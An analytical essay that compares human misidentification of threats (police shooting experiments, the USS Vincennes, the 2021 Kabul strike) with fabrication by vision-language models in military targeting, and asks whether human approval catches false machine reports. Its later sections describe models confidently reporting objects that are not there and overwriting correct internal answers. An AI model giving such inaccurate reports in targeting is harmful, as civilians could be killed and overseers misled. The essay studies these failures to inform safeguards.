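In *Emotion Guided Threat Detection*, Baumann and DeSteno (2010) asked students to write for seven minutes about something that had made them angry, something happy or their daily routine. The students then said whether men shown on a screen for three quarters of a second were holding a gun or a harmless object. All the men appeared to be white. Police1's trade article on the research, *Anger sets the stage for seeing threats where none exist*, describes four experiments.

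Angry students called harmless objects guns more often than they called guns harmless. Students who had written about their routine tended to make the opposite error, and happy students made both errors about equally often. In a second experiment, sad or disgusted students showed no bias towards seeing guns, so the effect does not come from negative emotion in general.

In the third experiment, the researchers told students that they would see a gun or a wallet too briefly to notice it, but showed only a cluster of dots for 50 milliseconds before covering it. Angry students guessed "gun" more often than others did. Since no object was shown, their eyesight could not explain the difference, and their expectations must have come from something other than the image.

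In the fourth experiment, students could revise each answer immediately, without seeing the picture again. After revising, the angry students made about as many errors as the neutral group. They must have kept enough information from the glimpse to answer correctly, which is hard to explain if the object had looked like a gun to them. A hasty decision or a response they could not stop would explain their initial errors.

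William Lewinski, who directs the Force Science Institute, a police research and training company, warned against applying these results to shootings by officers. He had interviewed more than 1,000 officers who had survived gunfights, and found that they were usually intense, worried or afraid, but not angry. The experiments do show that an emotion from an unrelated event can change what a person reports, but the shock experiments give some reason to doubt that fear has this effect.

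### Told what to expect

Paul Taylor tested the effect of expectation in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2020). In a firearms simulator, 306 serving officers heard a call about a man looking into the windows of a house. Some also heard that he "appears to be holding a gun", others heard that he appeared to be talking on a phone, and a control group heard nothing more. On the screen, the man quickly pulled one hand from his pocket and pointed either a gun or a phone.

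Police1's *How 'dispatch priming' can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* reports what share of officers in each group shot the man when he was holding a phone.

| What the dispatcher added | Officers who shot the man with the phone |
|---|---|
| He appears to be talking on a phone | 6% |
| Nothing | 28% |
| He appears to be holding a gun | 62% |

Every officer who saw the man draw a gun shot him, regardless of what the dispatcher had said. Taylor informally observed that officers who expected a phone fired much later. Sensitivity (d') also can't be calculated from a perfect hit rate without a correction, so the experiment cannot rule out some change in sensitivity.

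The formula for the best criterion shows that a careful observer would also change behaviour after such a message. For an observer with a d' of 2.48 and the costs from Correll's game, the best criterion produces false alarms in 17% of cases if guns and phones are equally likely. The figure rises to 34% if the observer believes that the chance of a gun is 80%, and falls to 6% if the observer believes it is 20%. Officers had good reason to use the dispatcher's information, since it usually comes from someone who has seen the suspect. The danger is that an officer who accepts a wrong report then needs very little evidence to confirm it.

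Not every warning has this effect. Mitchell and Flin (2007) gave British firearms officers either a threatening or a neutral briefing before a simulator exercise and found no significant difference in their decisions to shoot. Taylor's message named the object officers would have to identify, which may explain its strong effect.

### Stress or expectation

| Experiment | Pressure on participants | What the experimenters varied |
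|---|---|---|
| Payne | A deadline | The face shown before the object |
| Correll and colleagues | A deadline and points or small sums of money | The race of the target |
| Nieuwenhuys and colleagues | Painful hits from a cannon | Whether the cannon was on |
| Baumann and DeSteno | A very short view of the target | The participant's emotion |
| Taylor | A sudden movement in a simulator | What the dispatcher said |

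Only the cannon experiment varied the fear of harm. Taylor's scenario was probably stressful too, but all the groups faced the same scene, so stress cannot explain the differences between them. Results for the correct and incorrect messages differed by 56 percentage points, while the cannon added about 6 points. The tasks were very different. Taylor's officers each made one decision, with no chance to learn from earlier mistakes, while the Dutch officers made dozens. Still, the two figures suggest that a false report can do more damage than a moderate amount of fear.

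Time pressure is often part of a stressful situation, and in the experiments by Payne and Correll it made people worse at telling guns from other objects even though they were in no danger.

### USS Vincennes and scenario fulfilment

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The Airbus had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew knew that Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas.

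Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, compared the crew's statements with data from the ship's Aegis combat system. An operator had reported a military identification code that the crew linked to F-14s, but the system had recorded only a civilian code from the airliner. Fogarty thought the operator might have failed to adjust the equipment as the airliner flew on, and so picked up a military aircraft at Bandar Abbas.

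From then on, several people in the ship's combat information centre treated the aircraft as a fighter. One of them called out that it was descending and gaining speed as it approached. According to the recordings, it was climbing steadily and had reached about 12,000 feet when the ship fired. Fogarty concluded that this operator had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack the crew expected. The report calls this "scenario fulfillment", in which a person reads ambiguous information as confirming an event they already expect.

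Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first considering the aircraft a possible threat and deciding to fire. He acted on spoken reports from people whose job was to read the instruments, rather than on his own guess about an unclear shape, and at least one of those reports was false. The report that the aircraft was descending sounded like an observation by the time it reached him.

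The sensors had measured the altitude correctly, but the crew had to compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended examining whether the large display could show "ascending" or "descending" directly. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was tracking the same aircraft, judged that it was not a threat. He was not in a gunfight, but his crew had also not given him the same reports, so the comparison cannot isolate stress as the cause of the different judgments.

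Scenario fulfilment may not be the whole explanation. Fisher and Kingma (2001), in *Criticality of Data Quality as Exemplified in Two Disasters*, point to confusion over track numbers, the labels that ships give to aircraft. The system changed the airliner's number during the encounter, and the old number went to another aircraft, which was descending. Someone who looked up the old number could have read the screen correctly and still reported the wrong aircraft's altitude. The false altitude report would then have been a mistake about which aircraft the data described, though the expectation of an attack could still explain why nobody questioned it.

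### The Kabul strike and confirmation bias

On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and US forces were expecting another attack. They had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul. For about eight hours they followed one that belonged to Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation.

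Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and attributed it to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to interpret unclear evidence in its favour. The people watching correctly saw the car stop at a place that analysts associated with Islamic State, and saw men carry a bag and load containers, but they mistook the containers of water for explosives.

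Crew members on the Vincennes reported that a climbing aircraft was descending, which was wrong under any interpretation. In Kabul, most of the raw observations were correct, but a man seen loading a container could have been carrying water or a bomb. The error there was mainly a wrong inference about what the objects were and what the people intended.

Hours of watching can make this error worse. Suppose the odds that a car is carrying a bomb are 1 to 100, and analysts see five ambiguous actions. The updated odds are the original odds multiplied by how much more likely each action is for an attacker than for an innocent driver.

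| How much more likely the analysts think each action is for an attacker | Estimated chance of a bomb after five actions |
|---|---|
| No more likely | 1% |
| Twice as likely | 24% |
| Four times as likely | 91% |

If innocent drivers do the same things just as often, the correct answer is still 1%, whether the analyst has seen five actions or fifty. An analyst who treats every stop and every bag as separate evidence becomes more certain the longer the drone films. The calculation also assumes that the analyst judges each action independently, but an analyst who already suspects the driver may find the next bag more suspicious than the first.

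Said also found that video from about two minutes before the launch showed a child at the scene, though the child was easy to miss in real time. People looking for signs of an attack can make this kind of mistake without inventing anything, because they may just not notice a small figure in a courtyard. The strike team was also under pressure because it believed another bombing was imminent, but we cannot tell from a single case how the team would have judged the same video without that pressure.

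### What reduces the errors

More time helps when the person already has the necessary information, as the angry students' corrections show, but police officers often cannot wait. *Shoot or Don't Shoot? Tactical Gaze Control and Visual Attention Training* cites an experiment in which suspects with a gun pointed at the ground took an average of 360 milliseconds to raise it and fire, while officers who were already aiming took 380 milliseconds to shoot back.

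Holding the gun lower can give officers a little more time before they fire. Taylor later tested 313 officers in a similar scenario, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Low-Held Gun Can Reduce Police Officer Error, Study Shows* (2020). Some aimed at the suspect from the start, and others held the muzzle at about navel height. Of those who aimed from the start, 64% wrongly shot the man with the phone, compared with 30% of those who held the muzzle lower. The lower position also gives a clearer view of the suspect's hands, so officers may have made fewer errors partly because they could see better and partly because firing required an extra movement.

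Where officers look also matters. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a recent review of 15 eye-tracking studies, found that correct decisions were associated with quick, precise attention to the object in the suspect's hand. In a randomised trial with 87 participants, Martaindale found that a group given 20 minutes of vision training made a third as many decision errors as the control group and identified the object about 16% faster. The trained group therefore did not become more accurate just by slowing down. The cadet study also found better decisions in live-fire scenarios after gaze training.

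In *Training with anxiety*, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011) had 27 officers practise shooting against an opponent who, for half the training groups, shot back with coloured soap cartridges. Afterwards, anxiety no longer reduced the shooting accuracy of those who had practised under fire. But hitting an opponent is a different skill from recognising that someone is unarmed, and an officer who has only the first skill may be more likely to hit someone they have wrongly judged to be armed.

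Warning people about a bias can fail. In *Best laid plans*, drawing attention to race strengthened the stereotyped response even when participants were told not to use it. Training in the task seems more promising. Correll and colleagues trained students on the shooting game, and the results supported their view that practice affects the final decision more than the speed of the stereotype.

These methods suit decisions that take less than a second, and better eye movements would not have helped the analysts in Kabul identify what was in the containers. Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias in strike teams, including a "red team" whose job is to challenge the conclusion everyone else is reaching. Someone assigned to argue that the Corolla belonged to an ordinary family would at least have had a reason to search the courtyard for children.

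## Comparing machine fabrication with human misperception

A red team still consists of people, who may be as tense as the colleagues they are challenging. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposes a more radical remedy in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He argues that armed robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because robots do not feel fear. His argument applies to any machine that replaces a frightened observer, including a VLM that only describes drone imagery.

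### Arkin's argument, premise by premise

The part of the argument that concerns identification has three steps:

1. People misidentify targets partly through fear and partly through scenario fulfilment, for which Arkin's example is the USS Vincennes.
2. A machine needs no fear, no anger and no drive to protect itself.
3. A machine can therefore avoid these errors, and can hold its fire when it is unsure what a target is.

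Arkin states the conclusion as a possibility: "Robots need not be vulnerable to such patterns of behavior." The article also lists unsolved problems, including how to build software that can tell combatants from noncombatants. The errors of today's VLMs therefore do not refute his claim, but they do show that removing fear does not by itself prevent misidentification.

The first premise is partly right. Officers shot more surrendering suspects when they faced a cannon than when they knew it was off, but a false message from a dispatcher had a much larger effect. Much of Arkin's evidence is also not about identification. A 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office found that soldiers and marines in Iraq with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels, and 17% of all respondents agreed that all noncombatants should be treated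 as insurgents. Someone who kicks a civilian has usually not mistaken the civilian for a fighter. A machine without anger might well prevent such abuse, but its lack of anger would not help it tell a shovel from a rifle.

The second premise is the strongest. A commander can sacrifice a robot, so the robot does not need to fire before it has identified its target. But any observer who is out of danger has the same advantage. The team that followed Zemari Ahmadi's car in Kabul watched through a drone and still mistook containers of water for explosives. It was under pressure because it believed that other people were about to be bombed, and a machine guarding those people would have had no more time.

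The third step does not follow from the first two. Removing one cause of an error prevents the error only if it has no other cause, and prior override is another cause. Even without fear, a VLM that counts four legs on a five-legged dog reports what is usual instead of what the image shows, much as a crew member on the Vincennes reported that a climbing aircraft was descending.

Arkin could reply that a better-designed machine would have no such expectations. That is plausible for a simple program that compares successive altitude readings, and such a program might have helped the crew of the Vincennes. It is much less plausible for a VLM, which learns its expectations from the same training that teaches it to name objects. Those expectations are also usually correct. When researchers suppressed them in three LLaVA models, accuracy improved on surprising photographs and fell on ordinary ones.

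### One mistake, made by people and by models

The closest thing to a direct comparison uses an optical illusion. Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, gave 131 people and five VLMs the same picture. It shows a short sloping line inside a circle at the lower left and a column of 11 dots along the right edge. If someone extended the line with a ruler, it would hit the topmost dot. The researchers asked which dot the line would hit, counting once from the top (Q₁) and once from the bottom (Q₂), and combined the answers into an index:

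II = [(Q₁ − 1) + (11 − Q₂)] / 2

The index is 0 for a correct pair of answers and 10 for the largest possible error.

| | Dot from the top (correct: 1) | Dot from the bottom (correct: 11) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.65 | 6.36 | 4.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.22 | 5.40 | 4.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.78 | 4.86 | 4.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.30 | 3.97 | 5.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.10 | 5.00 | 6.04 |
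| GPT-5.5 Instant | 8.03 | 2.48 | 7.78 |

Only six people named the top dot when counting from the top, and the models did so in 2 of 299 trials. The models were probably not reproducing a description of the illusion, because the researchers asked four of them to name it and none could.

People and models all erred in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correct dot is at the end of the column and every wrong answer has to be too low. An observer who ignored the line and always named the middle dot would score 5, and three of the models scored within 0.2 of that.

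In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a linear probe on the vision encoder's output located the correct dot with an average error of 0.71 dots, while the model's answers were off by 4.2 to 5.6 dots. The researchers then used the logit lens, which estimates what the model would answer if it stopped at a given layer. Around layers 35 to 45 of 64, the correct answer, "1", was the most likely digit, with a peak probability of 40% to 50%. By the last layer, its probability had fallen to 4%, and "5" was the most likely digit at 29%. When the researchers had the model complete "The topmost dot is the" instead, the probability of "1" rose to 94% and stayed there.

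The model seems to reach the right answer partway through and then overwrite it. This is uncertain because the right answer, "1", is also a number that a model might favour regardless of the picture. A picture whose correct answer is dot 6 or 7 would be a better test, and Watanabe and colleagues recommend that future experiments put the correct dot in the middle of the column.

Warnings hardly helped. The model's average answer was 5.45 with the plain question, and between 5.10 and 5.35 when the researchers told it that the picture was an illusion, told it to ignore prior knowledge, or made it reason in steps. They also tried 390 introductory texts, including one that cast the model as a sniper, but none of the sets moved the average towards the correct dot. The average fell to 1.35 only when they gave the model the answer.

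Watanabe and colleagues suggest that VLMs learn this bias from training data in which people describe what they see. If so, a model could inherit a human error without the human state of mind. But extending a line is very different from recognising a weapon, and the study does not show that people and models would report the same nonexistent rifle.

### Can developers measure the bias and remove it?

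A defender of Arkin's position can concede that machines have biases and still argue that developers can find and fix them before anyone depends on the machine. Developers can run a machine through thousands of identical trials, which nobody can do with a frightened officer.

A developer can test a model on enough images to put an upper limit on its false alarm rate. If the true rate is F, the chance that the model makes no false report in n target-free images is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is about 5% when n = 3/F. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer would therefore need about 3,000 target-free images without a false report. The officers in the dispatch experiment, by contrast, made one decision each. The model's result would also apply to every copy of it, if the prompt and the kind of imagery stayed the same. A new version would need a new test, and 3,000 frames of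 the same empty road would be much weaker evidence than 3,000 different scenes.

Hallucination is hard to correct. Training Qwen2-VL to resist false presuppositions also made it deny the presence of real objects more often, and most of the other remedies described earlier recovered only part of the lost accuracy or replaced one error with another. Training improves people too, so a corrected model is fairly compared with a trained person rather than an untrained one in a panic.

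Measuring a model's bias is useful even if nobody can remove it, because a commander can decline to use a model whose false alarm rate is too high. This is a potential advantage of machines over people, but it depends on someone testing the models on realistic scenes without targets, which most published military studies have not done.

### Comparing the two errors line by line

No published study appears to have shown the same target images to both VLMs and people under stress. The table therefore puts results from very different tasks side by side, and the last column gives the strength of the evidence.

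| | People | VLMs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the error | Expectation, haste and sometimes fear | Learned expectation, leading questions and companion objects | Supported by evidence |
| Effect of degraded images | Probably more reliance on expectation | More answers that follow expectation | Inference for people, supported for VLMs |
| Effect of suggestion | 62% of officers told of a gun shot a man holding a phone, against 28% of those told nothing | Qwen2.5-VL accepted 36% of false presuppositions, but wrongly said "yes" to 19% of direct questions | Supported by evidence |
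| Expressed confidence | May report a guess as an observation | Often certain, even without an image | Supported for VLMs; unknown which is better calibrated on targets |
| Response to a second look | Can correct some hasty errors | Often repeats the error | Supported on other tasks, inference for targets |
| Repetition across observers or copies | Individuals differ, but one false message can mislead many | Copies share every bias, and different models share some | Supported on everyday images, inference for targets |
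| Who can be questioned afterwards | The person, whose memory may be wrong | The operator and developer; investigators can also rerun the model | Inference |

People and models differ most clearly when they are given a chance to reconsider an answer. The angry students in Baumann and DeSteno's experiment corrected many of their errors without seeing the picture again. A probe indicated that Qwen2.5-VL-32B held more accurate information than it reported, but asking it to think in steps did not get it to report that information. In the missing-part test, models kept many of their errors even after being told that a detector had not found the part.

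Repeated errors matter more in a model because it brings the same tendencies to every feed it reads, while an officer who tends to see rifles affects only one post. In the illusion study, Qwen2.5-VL-32B's answers varied only about a quarter as much as those of the 131 people. This compares one model answering repeatedly with 131 individuals, but a military would also be using one model repeatedly. The smaller Qwen model varied nearly as much as people did, so the uniformity is not a fixed property of VLMs.

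After the Vincennes incident, Rear Admiral Fogarty could ask the crew what they had seen, but he needed the ship's recordings to find out that some of it was wrong. A VLM can also produce an explanation on request, but the explanation is new text from the same process that produced the error. *Robots and Respect* says that people may have to hypothesise case by case about the "reasons" for the actions of complex autonomous weapons. Investigators could at least test such hypotheses about a VLM if someone had saved the image, the prompt and the exact version of the model. They could reword the question or erase the shovel and see whether the rifle disappeared from the report. People would still have to bear responsibility, and Arkin lists making it clear who is responsible among the unsolved problems.

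### Does a person catch the fabricated report?

Militaries usually answer these worries by promising that a person will approve each strike. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that such approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The fear is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

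Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested this with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The first experiment had 135 participants in a laboratory, and the second had 423 online.

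| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or hold fire when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The last figure is slightly odd. If people had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy in the second experiment should have ended near 45%. The paper reports that they reversed right answers less often, which should have left accuracy even higher, but the drop is large either way.

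The robot was persuasive even without a face or a voice. People reversed 65.1% of their identifications when a plain machine disagreed through a text box, and 67.9% when a talking humanoid did. Participants could consider the final image for as long as they liked, so haste does not explain the result. The robot's agreement raised the confidence of people who kept their first answer by about 16 points, although that agreement was random and carried no information.

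Were these people foolish? If a person is right with probability p and an independent adviser with probability a, the chance that the person is right when the two disagree is

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + a(1 − p)]

If a participant's first answer is right 72% of the time (p = 0.72), then when the adviser disagrees, the chance that this answer is right is 72% if the adviser is guessing, 39% if the adviser is right 80% of the time, and 22% if the adviser is right 90% of the time. Switching is sensible for anyone who believes the adviser is better, and participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Their mistake was to believe the robot was better without evidence, even though it had introduced itself as fallible. Nobody told them which answers were right, so they couldn't check this belief.

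Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model real targeting. It tests memory for a symbol that is no longer visible, so checking the image again could not settle the answer. The task is therefore a poor model of an analyst who can zoom in on the alleged rifle, though a better one of an analyst looking at a grey smudge. When contradicted, participants were less likely to change their answer if they had first identified civilians than if they had first identified enemies, which is mildly reassuring.

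### Aircraft, cadets and soldiers

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly obscured aircraft. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. In the easier half of the experiment, they could check the recommendation against the picture.

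Participants changed their first answer 23% of the time. Random advice contradicts a first answer in about half of cases, so they switched in at most about 46% of disagreements, less often than Holbrook's participants. They switched more often when the aircraft was harder to see. The estimated chance of switching on an algorithm's advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a little more and fell to 16% for those with the most. These figures measure reliance, not error, because half of the advice was correct.

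The participants were members of the public. On average, they got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The comparison covers only the easier aircraft, which participants could identify from the picture.

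| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice accuracy | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, when the advice was wrong (estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

I think the last row overstates aversion, which it shows as a far bigger problem than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But the count for cadets is 516, about the same as the total number of easier trials in which they had AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524, since four of the nine conditions used AI). If the count included trials in which the advice agreed with the first answer, a cadet who kept a correct answer would be counted as having rejected correct advice.

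The cadets' resistance to wrong advice looks more solid, although the researchers surveyed them in 2025 and the public in 2022. Training may explain the resistance, but the experiment cannot establish that. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing (8.5% versus 4.6%). That is sensible if the label is true, but in this experiment the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the other one.

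People with military experience may even be too suspicious of machines. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a real AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially when many civilians were at risk. This difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no automation bias.

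This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer recommends. But willingness to approve a strike is different from the ability to spot a false report, and a general distrust of machines does not help an officer identify which of ten reports contains an invented rifle. The effect of detail could also be dangerous with a VLM, which supplies details as readily for an invented object as for a real one.

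An Australian study comes closest to testing how people respond to a false weapon report. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed officer cadets video clips of a person holding a rifle or a camera, or a gun or a phone. Each clip had either no label or a correct or incorrect one in the style of vision software. The cadets played a gunner protecting colleagues and clicked to shoot. The labels had no significant effect in these simple scenes, where the cadets were confident in what they saw. But the two rounds had only 54 and 27 cadets, so they could have missed a modest effect, and even a few additional shootings per hundred would matter.

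These results are more consistent than they first appear, because people resist a false report when they know the task and can see the object clearly, and accept it when they are unsure. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar pattern outside the military. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not, and all four of those had experts doing tasks from their own work. A VLM is also more likely to rely on learned priors when the image is poor, so human checking is probably weakest on the images where it is most needed.

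### When a person and a model err differently

People and models can correct each other when they make different mistakes. Suppose a model reports a rifle leaning against the white van. An analyst with a clear image and half a minute to check it sees that no rifle is there. People did far better than models on the missing-part test, so a person without time pressure would have caught most of those fabrications. A model can also correct a person. An officer who has just heard a radio report of a gunman may mistake a shovel in a man's hands for a rifle, while a model that was not given the report answers "a shovel" to a neutral question.

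How much a human check helps depends on two rates. Let e be the share of the model's false reports that the person would have believed anyway, and s the share of disagreements in which the person gives way. The share of false reports that survive the check is

e + (1 − e)s

If e is 5%, about 60% of the false reports survive at the 58% reversal rate from Holbrook's first experiment, and about 13% survive at the cadets' rate of 8.3%. In the earlier example with rare weapons, a second check had to reject more than three quarters of the false reports before a confirmed report was more likely to be true than false. The cadets' rate would meet that standard, but the 58% rate would fall far short. Both rates come from artificial tasks, so the difference between them is more informative than either rate alone.

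If a person and a VLM share an expectation, they are more likely to make the same error, and checking one against the other loses its value. Shown the Watanabe illusion, they would often both report a dot near the middle, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Something similar could happen if an officer expects an ambush and the scene contains helmets and sandbags, although no experiment has tested this.

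An organisation can protect useful disagreements by having the analyst record what is in the image before reading the model's report, keeping the radio report out of the model's prompt, and sending any conflict to a third reviewer with a different image. Recording a first answer is not enough by itself, because Holbrook's participants recorded theirs and then abandoned them. Their first answers were right 72% of the time, but after the robot disagreed, only 54% of their answers were right. Preserving the first answers for someone else to weigh would therefore have saved information.

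People also have to act on the machine's corrections. The Vincennes had accurate data on board, but the crew acted on a spoken report that contradicted them. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the Aegis system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. That slightly overstates the case, because Fogarty's findings concern a civilian code and altitude readings that the crew still had to interpret.
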